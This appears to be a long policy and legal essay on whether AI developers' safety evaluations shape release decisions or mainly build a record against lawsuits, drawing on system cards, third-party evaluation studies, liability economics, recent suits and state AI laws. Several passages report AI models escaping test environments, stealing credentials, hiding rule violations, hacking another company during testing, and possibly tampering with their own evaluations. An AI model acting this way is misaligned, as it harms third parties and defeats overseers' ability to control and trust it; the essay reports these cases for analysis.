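In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, including its classifiers for dangerous chemical and biological content. When it announced version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, it described biological risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models were passing most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. In such cases, the company added the safeguards as a precaution.

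Anthropic also supported an extensive wet-lab trial, which involves physical laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, especially because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This delay weakens a reassuring result more than an alarming one. If an old model gave people a lot of help, newer ones probably would too, but they might also do so if the old one gave very little.

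Once the safeguards are in place, the quick biology tests are unlikely to change the decision to use them. Sonnet 5 scored 0.45 on a set of virology questions with images, about twice the expert average of 0.221. It passed Anthropic's threshold on one of two longer virology tasks and narrowly missed the threshold on the other, scoring 0.79 against 0.80. On a DNA design test, it succeeded for half the number of pathogens needed to reach even the "low concern" level. Anthropic attributed the narrow miss to skipped steps in the model's answers and to outside databases that limited its requests, not to a real decline in ability. It concluded that strong safeguards were warranted. Anthropic had already treated the less capable Sonnet 4.6 as needing them, so it is hard to think of plausible scores that would have led the company to remove them.

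This doesn't make the precaution a mistake, since a company that waits for a conclusive trial may wait through several generations of models. But it does make tests of the safeguards more valuable than further tests of what the model knows. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary, reports that the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its safeguard classifiers and retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. In June, the Sonnet 5 system card had still called the safeguards sufficient to keep that risk very low.

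Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later gave a firmer reason for the safeguards. In a reply to a critic, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that they are very strong because the company had seen concerning results in uplift trials and had blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for bioweapons. He was defending his company in a public argument, but his account is compatible with the one from February. Anthropic could have introduced the safeguards as a precaution, then kept or strengthened them because of later trials. Those trials would then have informed decisions about the safeguards, though they came too late to affect the original choice.

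A severe risk rating does not necessarily keep an OpenAI model from the public. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #181* that OpenAI classified its Astra model as "Critical" in cybersecurity while the model was still on track for a wide release. The rating could have affected the release by determining which safeguards the model needed.

### Testing a model behind the frontier

Anthropic left out the expensive tests when it evaluated Sonnet 5, which was less capable than models the company had already released. All of its chemical and biological tests on the model were automated, and it ran no uplift trials, no expert red-teaming for chemical or biological weapons and no new staff survey. It said openly that it left these out because Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier. A developer that wanted the thickest possible record would have run them anyway.

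The system card is still about 145 pages long. As with Fable 5.1, many of those pages (about thirty) are mostly product information. Another long part covers the model's apparent welfare, including its preferences and how it describes its own circumstances. That part has little to do with whether the model is safe to release.

Other tests concerned the people who would use Sonnet 5. Anthropic tested how the model handles conversations about self-harm and eating disorders, and how well it resists prompt injection. Results from a stronger model could not have replaced these tests, because models differ in these respects for reasons that have little to do with overall ability. In Anthropic's coding tool, for example, Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. A bad enough result on these tests could have led to a new safeguard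 or a delay.

The automated tests of dangerous abilities had a narrower use. Anthropic had already judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research. Sonnet 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test of research ability, so the company concluded that it didn't cross the threshold either. Anthropic had to run the tests to make that argument, and the results weren't entirely predictable. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 4.7 at writing a compiler, and it generally beat both recent Opus models at predicting which altered shells of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble correctly.

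If Sonnet 5 had unexpectedly beaten Mythos 5 at something dangerous, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to run the expensive trials it skipped. A cheap test that could prompt such trials can be worthwhile even when almost everyone expects an unremarkable result. But Anthropic may not have needed every test in the set, since two or three good comparisons might have served the purpose as well.

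### Outside findings without a public response

Developers also get findings from tests they did not order. Casper, Singh, Kamachee and colleagues (2026), in the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, looked for public evidence that companies act on such findings. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models, of which they classed 211 as adverse. An adverse finding had to come from empirical work on an identifiable model or developer and point to a possible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own frameworks.

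Casper and colleagues then examined 179 findings that met preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company described a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. They also documented some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

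The study recorded no response to 86% of serious findings, but companies did not necessarily ignore them. A company may fix a weakness without announcing it, especially if the announcement would help attackers find similar ones. It may address many findings at once when it trains its next model and credit none of them. It may also have replaced the model before the outside report came out. Or it may have investigated the finding and decided, perhaps correctly, that it did not matter much, in which case the finding informed a decision even though the study recorded no response.

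The opposite error is possible too. A company can credit an outside evaluator for a safeguard that it was going to introduce anyway.

The study is indirect evidence about whether developers test for show, because outsiders chose and ran these evaluations. It is stronger evidence that outsiders usually cannot tell from the public record whether a company quietly fixed a problem, considered it and disagreed, or never looked at it. If many companies were ignoring serious findings, better tests alone would do little to make releases safer.

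Some companies publish responses that are fairly easy to trace. On August 4, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic had reported three other incidents a few days earlier, in which a misconfigured test environment let its models reach real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published at the end of August, describes changes the company made after these incidents. It attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to flaws in the models' behaviour, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

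### Findings that changed what developers did

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 instead of releasing it generally. According to the unofficial *Overview*, it did so because of the model's cybersecurity ability, and the Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Mythos Preview scored 100% on Cybench, but Opus 4.6 had scored almost the same in February and had gone on general release, so the Cybench score is unlikely to explain the different decisions. Anthropic presumably gave more weight to CyberGym and to what its staff saw the model do. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview had escaped from their test environments, stolen login credentials and covered up rule violations.

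Amodei later listed the delay of Mythos among safety measures that had cost Anthropic a lot commercially. He has an interest in saying so, but it is hard to explain why a company would hold back its best product if its findings made no difference. Mythos Preview was also the first model that Anthropic assessed under version 3.0 of its policy, which puts less weight on pass-or-fail thresholds, according to *Section 2* of the same unofficial summary. The company therefore made one of its most restrictive release decisions without a rule that required it, which shows that a test can affect a release even if nobody has written down in advance what each result would mean.

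The safeguards on Fable 5, the version of the next model that Anthropic made widely available in June, fit the same pattern. Anthropic explains in a revision of the system card that when a request for help with developing advanced AI triggers one set of these safeguards, an Opus model takes over from Fable 5. Anthropic would have little commercial reason to give customers a weaker model for those requests unless it was worried about what the stronger one could do.

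By August Anthropic also had a more capable model, called Model 2 in its risk report, that it intended to keep for internal use. This is weaker evidence because the reason may not be safety. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 might be too dangerous to release or too specialised to sell, or that Anthropic might not want to help its competitors.

OpenAI also changed its plans. In July, an agent it was testing hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced the following month that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, and that it also delayed a release, citing a safety review. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, to improve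 safety.

These companies changed their plans because of how models behaved during testing, which no benchmark score would have captured. Some of that behaviour was noticed only by luck. Mowshowitz points out that the models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and that the company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. A developer could run a huge number of tests and still miss the most important thing that happened in them.

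### Signs of too little testing

Before the launch of Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. METR wanted to quickly set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but Mythos 5 did too well for the tasks to provide one. It solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR wrote that it would need to develop more hard tasks to find the limit through testing alone. It still judged, based partly on trends and on a small amount of extra information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks.

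For its September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and ran a small number of evaluations. The assessment relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including a staff interview, answers to a questionnaire and scores on 212 benchmarks. METR worked unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed it off. METR's own testing of the model was probably scarcer and more useful than the benchmark scores Anthropic supplied.

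METR's review of the August risk report's argument about misalignment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was also limited. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

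Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This makes the report much less useful for decisions, and the problem will get worse as limited abilities stop keeping the risk low.

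Some of the shortage comes from haste. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model extensively to debug the software for evaluating it. It did not think this had caused a significant problem with Opus 4.6, but it warned that teams on tight schedules might accept code changes they did not fully understand, which could let a model with bad intentions tamper with its own tests.

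More time would help only up to a point. Cotra argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the benchmark. Running a hundred more such benchmarks would not make the answer much clearer. METR lacked harder tasks to give Mythos 5, and people have to invent those.

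### Whether anyone admits to a legal motive

In these documents, no developer cites protection in a lawsuit as a reason for running a test. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework comes closest, but complying with a regulator's rules differs from preparing for a claim by an injured user.

The records contain no admission that developers run evaluations to protect themselves in court, but this is weak evidence against that motive, because a company would be foolish to write it down where an opponent could obtain it in discovery. The motive is therefore inferred from developers' incentives, and some of the record fits it poorly. A company concerned mainly with its legal defence would be unlikely to publish that it had skipped expert red-teaming, or that a model had helped to debug its own evaluation in a hurry. Rapid progress in model capabilities is a simpler explanation for most of the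 saturated tests.

Anthropic dropped or demoted several tests once they became too easy for its models. A legal motive would be easier to suspect if a developer kept paying for an expensive test, unchanged, long after its results had stopped mattering. Anthropic's rerun of a saturated influence test for Opus 5.5 comes closer to that pattern, though the company may just have wanted to compare the two models.

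## How liability rewards a record of testing and sometimes punishes one

No developer has admitted to testing a model with a lawsuit in mind, so the case for a legal motive depends on what a developer stands to gain or lose in court. The record of a test may help a developer's defence even if the test informed no decision, but a bad result from a very informative test may help the other side.

### How a file of tests helps the defence

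The user in the chlorine gas example can sue the developer for carelessness before he knows what went wrong inside the company. *Negligence & AI* (Och, 2026), written by a practising litigator, explains that people in his position can sue several companies at once and use discovery to find out which of them controlled the risk.

The court then needs a standard to compare the developer's conduct with, but the United States has no single federal standard for careful AI development. Och expects courts to piece one together from industry practice, companies' internal policies, voluntary frameworks, expert testimony and hindsight about which precautions were available. Much of that list concerns process. A jury will struggle to judge whether a model was safe enough, but it can see whether the developer had a test plan, followed it and kept the results.

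Records can also help with other parts of the case. Negligence covers only harms that a developer could have foreseen, and Och thinks risk assessments and testing protocols may be critical in deciding what was foreseeable. Version histories and audit trails can show which version of a model gave the harmful answer, and this may settle an argument about causation before it becomes expensive.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, come close to recommending tests for the record. They write that certification against a safety standard will almost never decide an American negligence case by itself. But they expect the paperwork from a good certification process to help insurers defend their customers in court, whether or not the certificate carries any weight. (Trout and two co-authors work for a company that maintains one of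 the standards the report compares.)

They also expect courts to keep using the Hand formula, which weighs the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would have prevented. A court that applied it perfectly would give no credit for a test that could change nothing, so a record of such a test has legal value only if the judge or jury can't tell a useful test from a useless one. That is quite likely, because jurors would hear about question sets and agent tasks years after the event, from experts hired by the two sides. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, sympathises with the juror who must decide ten years later which evaluations a reasonable company would have chosen in "a very messy and very nascent field".

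The vast majority of viable injury claims settle before judgment, according to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. A record of testing can still affect the settlement, because each side bargains based on what it thinks a jury would do. If the developer's lawyers can point to two hundred pages of test results, they can probably offer the injured user less.

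### What the record is worth

Suppose the developer in the earlier safeguards example is considering the 60% test, which can't change its choice of safeguards. The test costs 1. There is a 2% chance that the model will hurt someone who then sues, and losing the suit would cost the developer 500. Its lawyers think that it would lose 60% of the time without a record of the test and 30% of the time with one. Its expected legal costs are:

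$$\text{without the record: } 0.02 \times 0.60 \times 500 = 6$$

$$\text{with the record: } 0.02 \times 0.30 \times 500 = 3$$

The record saves the developer 3 and the test costs 1, so the developer comes out 2 ahead although the test informed nothing.

The argument depends mostly on the drop in the chance of losing from 60% to 30%. If the other figures stay the same, the test is worth its cost whenever its record cuts that chance by more than 10 percentage points. Courts have decided too few cases against AI developers for anyone to measure the real effect. It could be close to zero if the user's lawyer asks what the developer would have done if the model had failed and a witness has to answer "the same thing", because the test would then look as if it had been run for show.

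But a developer can use the same record in many lawsuits. If it faced ten separate risks of this kind, and the record helped equally with each, a test costing 1 would save 30. The incentive is therefore strongest for companies with very many users. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement of claims about children's safety. Cutting the chance of a loss that size by one percentage point would be worth $180 million, and few safety tests cost nearly that much.

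### Custom and the tugboat radios

Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts treat a company's failure to follow its industry's usual practices as strong evidence of negligence. They add that meeting regulatory duties is usually necessary to avoid liability, but not sufficient. This adds to the pressure on developers to copy competitors' tests, even ones their own engineers think are useless.

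A shipping case established that following industry custom is not always a defence. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the captains missed weather warnings that would have sent them into shelter. Most tug owners did not supply radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) a federal appeals court held the tugs' owner liable. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts have the final word on what care requires.

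*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) uses this case to argue that voluntary AI standards may already have legal force. If a court asks what was reasonable, not just what was common, a claimant can point to a published framework even if most of the industry ignores it.

Hand also noted that some tugs carried radios. He wrote that a court could at least say the owners who thought the device necessary were right, "and the others too slack". In this way, one company's extra precaution can become everyone's minimum. If one developer starts testing its chatbots for advice about household chemicals and reports the results in its system card, the injured user's lawyer can now show the jury that card and ask why the defendant did less. Trout and colleagues warn insurers that a single ruling can raise the level of care expected of a whole class of customers overnight.

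If juries mostly compare developers with each other, this can lead to a testing race that leaves all of them worse off. For example, two developers might each face a 2% risk of a suit that costs 500 if lost. A developer that has tested as much as its rival loses 60% of suits, so its expected legal costs are 6. One that has tested more loses 30%, which lowers them to 3, and one that has tested less loses 90%, which raises them to 9. Whatever its rival does, a developer therefore saves 3 in expected legal costs by adding a worthless test that costs 1. If both add it, each still has expected legal costs of 6 and has also spent 1 on the test. Neither can then drop the test alone without raising its expected legal costs by 3.

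Two facts count against a simple version of this story. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a storm warning by radio would have changed where the captains went, so the case does not directly support requiring a test whose result nobody would act on, though a jury may miss the difference. Developers also drop tests, as Anthropic did with several saturated ones, so if a race of this kind exists, it has not been strong enough to stop that.

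A developer's own commitments can also raise the standard it is held to. Och warns that claimants may present a company's internal policies and public promises as a duty it took on and failed to meet. She advises companies to keep such policies realistic and to be able to show that staff follow them. A developer that promises a particular test therefore has a legal reason to keep running it after it has become useless, or to promise less in the first place. Anthropic's move away from prespecified tests reduced its exposure to this argument, although the company's stated reasons for the change are plausible without a legal motive.

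### How an unclear standard affects care

In *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986), the legal scholar Richard Craswell and the economist John Calfee studied how companies behave when they can't be sure what a court will count as careful. If the legal standard were perfectly clear and set at the efficient level, a company would spend just enough on precautions to meet it. Uncertainty gives the company a reason to spend less, because it may get away with being careless. It also gives the company a reason to spend more, because each extra precaution makes a court less likely to blame it, in addition to any harm the precaution prevents.

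The balance depends on how quickly the chance of blame falls as the developer takes more care. Suppose a developer can choose a basic, middle or high level of care. If courts mostly agree about the standard, they blame the developer for harm 95% of the time at the basic level, 50% at the middle level and 5% at the high level. If courts disagree widely, those chances are 55%, 50% and 45%. The two right-hand columns below show the developer's expected total cost in each case.

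| Level of care | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's cost if courts mostly agree | Developer's cost if courts disagree widely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0 | 36 | 36 | 34.20 | 19.80 |
| Middle | 10 | 22 | 32 | 21.00 | 21.00 |
| High | 18 | 17 | 35 | 18.85 | 25.65 |

The middle level is best for society. If courts mostly agree, the developer chooses the high level, because spending 8 more on care almost removes the risk of blame. If courts disagree widely, the developer chooses the basic level, because more care hardly affects its chance of losing.

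The same result has a compact form. Let *x* be spending on care, *H(x)* the expected harm and *q(x)* the chance that a court would blame the developer for that harm. Society wants to minimise *x + H(x)*, while the developer minimises *x + q(x)H(x)*. At the efficient level of spending, *x\**, the developer wants to go further if

$$-q'(x^*)\,H(x^*) > 1 - q(x^*)$$

The left side is what the developer saves because slightly more care makes blame less likely. The right side is the share of the prevented harm that the developer would never have paid for anyway.

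This result does not clearly predict that AI developers now test too much. Och expects different states to reach inconsistent conclusions about AI and negligence, which resembles the situation in which courts disagree widely and the developer tests too little. The pressure to test too much would grow as rulings accumulated and the standard became clearer, but it would disappear if the standard became exact.

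Lawsuits could also produce too many tests for everyday harms and too few for disasters. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a victim of AI-assisted fraud may never find out that AI was involved, and that no company can pay damages greater than its resources. A developer would therefore escape much of the cost of a catastrophe. Someone hurt by a chatbot's advice, by contrast, has a transcript as evidence.

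In Craswell and Calfee's model, even excessive care reduces harm, whereas a test run purely for the record reduces only the chance of blame. If jurors can see a record more easily than they can see how safe a product is, a developer worried about lawsuits may get more protection for its money from the record. Courts could weaken that incentive by judging the product rather than the paperwork. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts examine an AI system's safety architecture as a stand-in for the care its makers took. A test that led to no change in the safeguards would presumably count for little under that approach.

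### Testing in current lawsuits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Zweifel-Keegan, in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, all eight allege that the company marketed ChatGPT as safe while hurrying its safety testing. One of Arizona's counts alleges that OpenAI released a dangerous and addictive product without adequate testing. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe a related allegation, based partly on whistleblowers' accounts, that OpenAI should have known of the dangers and still rushed from one release to the next.

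Most of these claims rely on consumer protection law, although Arkansas also alleges negligence. Under that law, the states can argue that thin testing made OpenAI's public statements about safety misleading, without showing that a missed test caused a particular injury. They can make this argument even if the test was useless and skipping it could not have harmed anyone. This also gives developers a reason to keep records that match their advertising.

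OpenAI replied that it had already built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. The suits are still at an early stage. The states want local juries to hear them and are asking for civil penalties and court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI puts certain safeguards in place. California's attorney general filed another suit in November. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026), it accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public.

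Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) accuses them of the "careless introduction of ChatGPT to Florida and the world". Its allegations about testing concern GPT-4o, a model from 2024. According to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*, the state alleges that OpenAI spent one week evaluating the model and that Altman personally overruled safety staff who demanded more time. Florida also alleges that the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks later admitted that the process was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it".

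Matthew and Maria Raine had made a very similar allegation in August 2025, when they sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety evaluation into a week to release GPT-4o before a competing Google product. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. Many more private suits have followed. Bernard and Hendrix report that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners had filed a dozen cases against OpenAI in California before adding four more in October, and that the courts have consolidated many of them into one coordinated proceeding.

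*Garcia v. Character Technologies* got further than most such cases, but it settled before a jury could consider whether the company had taken reasonable care. Megan Garcia sued the makers of a role-playing chatbot in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son's suicide. According to Fathom's account, the court let the negligence claim go ahead because Garcia alleged that the developers knew of the product's risks when they released it, which made the harm foreseeable. In January 2026, the defendants agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or ask to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

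These allegations are untested, but they show what a developer's lawyers have to worry about. A claimant can make a simple and damaging story out of a one-week evaluation. A longer evaluation would have made that harder, even if the extra weeks had found nothing. The claims may also be right. If OpenAI's safety staff did ask for more time, they presumably expected to learn something from it. A lawsuit that punishes a company for cutting short a useful evaluation serves the purpose of negligence law.

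Testing can also cause the harm that people sue over. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues imagined a company whose researchers test whether a model can write a computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. The hacking of Hugging Face in July 2026 by an OpenAI agent under test closely resembled this scenario. The following month, fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). Iowa's suit in October has a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents, and Arizona alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting incidents from consumers. This legal pressure falls most heavily on realistic agent tests, which are some of the most informative, because an agent under test can break into other people's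 computers and a fixed list of questions can't.

### When a result becomes evidence

A developer's candour can also help the people suing it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too eager to agree with users, and it published an analysis of what had gone wrong. According to PPC Land, a trade publication, Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's statements about that episode. *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, a legal commentary by The Innovation Attorney, argues that states see the episode as possible evidence that OpenAI had not tested the update properly before release. The October suits also cite OpenAI's admissions about Hugging Face.

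Regulators can demand documents even without a lawsuit, so an opponent may still obtain a test report that never appears in a system card. On the day of the eight state filings, the Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for records of security incidents and safeguards.

The earlier example can be extended to show how this affects a developer's choice of tests. As before, the test costs 1 and a clean result reduces expected legal costs from 6 to 3. Now suppose that the test might produce a bad result and that the developer would launch the model unchanged anyway. The bad result would prove that the developer knew of the danger, raising its chance of losing to 95%. It would also double the cost of losing to 1,000, because juries can punish a company that knowingly ignores a risk. Expected legal costs would rise to 19, which is 13 more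 than without the test. If *b* is the chance of a bad result, the developer's net gain from testing is

$$3(1-b) - 13b - 1 = 2 - 16b$$

The test saves the developer money only if the chance of a bad result is below one in eight. A developer considering only its legal costs would run tests that its model will almost certainly pass and avoid the rest.

The calculation changes if the developer can fix what it finds. Suppose a repair costs 5 and removes the risk of a suit. After a bad result, the developer pays 5 for the repair instead of expecting legal costs of 6, so even a bad result leaves it slightly better off before the cost of the test. The test is then worth its cost unless a bad result is certain. Discovery therefore deters testing mainly when a developer expects problems that it can't fix cheaply or won't delay a launch to fix, which are also the problems outsiders would most like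 to know about.

A developer that fears a bad result can skip the test, have lawyers commission it, or write up the result vaguely. Rane, in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, argues that AI companies are best able to foresee harm from their products but have the least incentive to look for it. Similarly, Trout and colleagues write that when investigating an accident, companies and insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and bury findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. They say there is evidence of this in cyber insurance and see no reason why AI should be different.

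Some of the best evidence comes from *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, which draws on more than sixty interviews with lawyers, insurers, forensic investigators and others who deal with data breaches. American law generally lets clients keep confidential communications with their lawyers out of court, along with many documents that lawyers order in preparation for a lawsuit, so companies often have a law firm hire the investigators after a breach. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods found that the lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and restricted who inside the company could see the findings. As a result, the engineers who could have prevented another breach might never learn how the first one happened.

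This protection is unreliable. After Capital One lost the data of about 100 million Americans in 2019, the bank's law firm hired Mandiant, a security company, to investigate. In 2020, a federal court ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to the customers suing it. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for the same kind of work, and the judge concluded that it would have commissioned a similar report without any prospect of a lawsuit. The bank had also shared the report with about fifty employees and four regulators. An AI developer that used its pre-release tests to decide whether to launch would have the same difficulty keeping the results out of court, because the tests would have an ordinary business purpose, and the difficulty would grow as more people used the results.

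Meta used all three responses in handling research on young users, if its critics are right. In 2021, a former employee, Frances Haugen, released internal studies of how Instagram affected teenagers, and states later used the company's own research against it. The Washington Post reported in September 2025 that after the leak, Meta's lawyers began to screen, edit and sometimes block research into the safety of children using its virtual reality products. According to documents that current and former employees gave to Congress, the company suggested that researchers limit the risk of sensitive studies either by involving lawyers, so that legal privilege would cover the work, or by describing their findings more vaguely and avoiding terms such as "illegal".

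Meta disputed this account. It said that its critics had put together a few examples to fit a false story, and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including young people's safety, in the same division since the start of 2022. People suing Meta also allege that it abandoned a study in 2020 after early results showed that users who left Facebook for a week felt less depressed and lonely. Meta says that it stopped because the study's method was flawed. Outsiders would have trouble telling which explanation is true.

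State attorneys general are now making many of the same arguments against OpenAI that they made against Meta, so a cautious lawyer for an AI company could conclude that Meta's mistake was to study the harm. But people who believe a product has hurt their children need some way to find out what the company knew, and discovery in the Meta case gave them one.

Avoiding tests has legal risks too. A claimant can argue that the developer should have known of a danger, and a jury may be harder on a company that seems to have deliberately avoided finding out. Van der Merwe and colleagues think, for example, that a developer could plausibly be liable if it released a model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse. Skipping a test that every competitor runs is much riskier for a developer than skipping a new test that nobody else has tried, yet new tests may be the most likely to find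 something unexpected.

### A prediction about which tests developers choose

Together, the two pressures should lead developers to run many tests that a model is likely to pass and few that are likely to reveal problems. A developer worried about lawsuits would run its industry's standard tests on every model and document them thoroughly. It would spend less on open-ended searches for dangers that it could not easily fix. As a result, it could publish a very long system card without knowing enough about its model.

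This prediction is based on incentives, and the public record so far only partly fits it. A company that wanted a record without bad results would be unlikely to repeat a test that keeps producing a worrying score, as Anthropic did with its influence test, or to publish incidents in which its models got out of control. But Anthropic described the influence result as inconclusive, wording that a careful lawyer might prefer, although the test's known faults are also a good reason for it.

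A developer could provide better evidence by asking its staff, before each test, to write down the chance of a bad result and what the company would do about one. If staff gave nearly every test in a large set a negligible chance of a bad result, and planned no response to one, the prediction would look much stronger. Researchers could also compare models a company sells to the public with models it keeps for internal use. Far fewer outsiders could sue over an internal model, so tests run for the record should be rarer for internal models. The comparison would be rough, because public products need some tests that internal ones do not.

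If a court holds a developer liable for omitting a particular test, researchers can see whether other developers adopt it and whether the results ever alter a release. States have now quoted OpenAI's admissions in court, so if fear of lawsuits strongly influences disclosure, OpenAI's future accounts of its failures should become shorter and vaguer than those of companies that face fewer suits. Discovery in the OpenAI cases could provide the most direct evidence, because the states can ask for messages showing who ordered each test, who cancelled any, and why. If the cases settle early, most of those messages will probably stay private.

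## Reasons for extra testing besides lawsuits

Until those messages become public, the legal explanation has to be weighed against others. A developer may run a test that cannot change a release because a regulator requires it, because the company promised to run it, or because large organisations tend to collect more information than they use. It may also want an impressive result for a launch announcement, or be doing research. Each of these motives should leave somewhat different evidence from fear of lawsuits, although one test can easily serve several motives.

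### What the new laws require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The central provision, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires these companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, tests its models against them and applies safeguards based on the results. With each new model, the company must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, including the results and the role outsiders played. It can include all of this in a system card. The company must also send a state agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally, normally every three months.

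This provision doesn't require any particular test or passing score. The developer chooses what to test and is legally bound by that choice. The framework must cover how the developer reviews its assessments "as part of the decision to deploy", so the results are meant to inform release decisions, but the developer also writes that part of the framework.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The replacement, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027, and copies most of the wording of California's law. The attorney general will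 be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and a company that breaks its own framework commits a violation. A new office will be able to add reporting rules.

Illinois passed a similar act in May 2026, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), and the governor signed it in early July. It adds an annual outside audit from January 1, 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists what the auditor must report, including whether the company has substantially complied with the act, any material departures from it, and the state of the company's internal controls. The list doesn't require the auditor to check whether a test could have changed a decision, so a company could pass the audit with perfect records of a useless test.

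The European Union's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring a link between results and action. It is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk and go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Before release, they must normally give the EU's AI Office a report that justifies this judgement, names foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold, and explains how they made the decision. The report must include all relevant test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

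| | California | New York | Illinois | European Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration in 2027, framework and audits in 2028 | Duties in August 2025, enforcement in August 2026 |
| Test results | Published summary | Published summary | Published summary | All relevant results, sent to the AI Office |
| Link to release | Developer describes its own process | Developer describes its own process | Developer describes its own process | Release only if the developer judges the risk acceptable |
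| Outside check | Developer describes its use of outsiders | Developer describes its use of outsiders | Annual compliance audit | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover |

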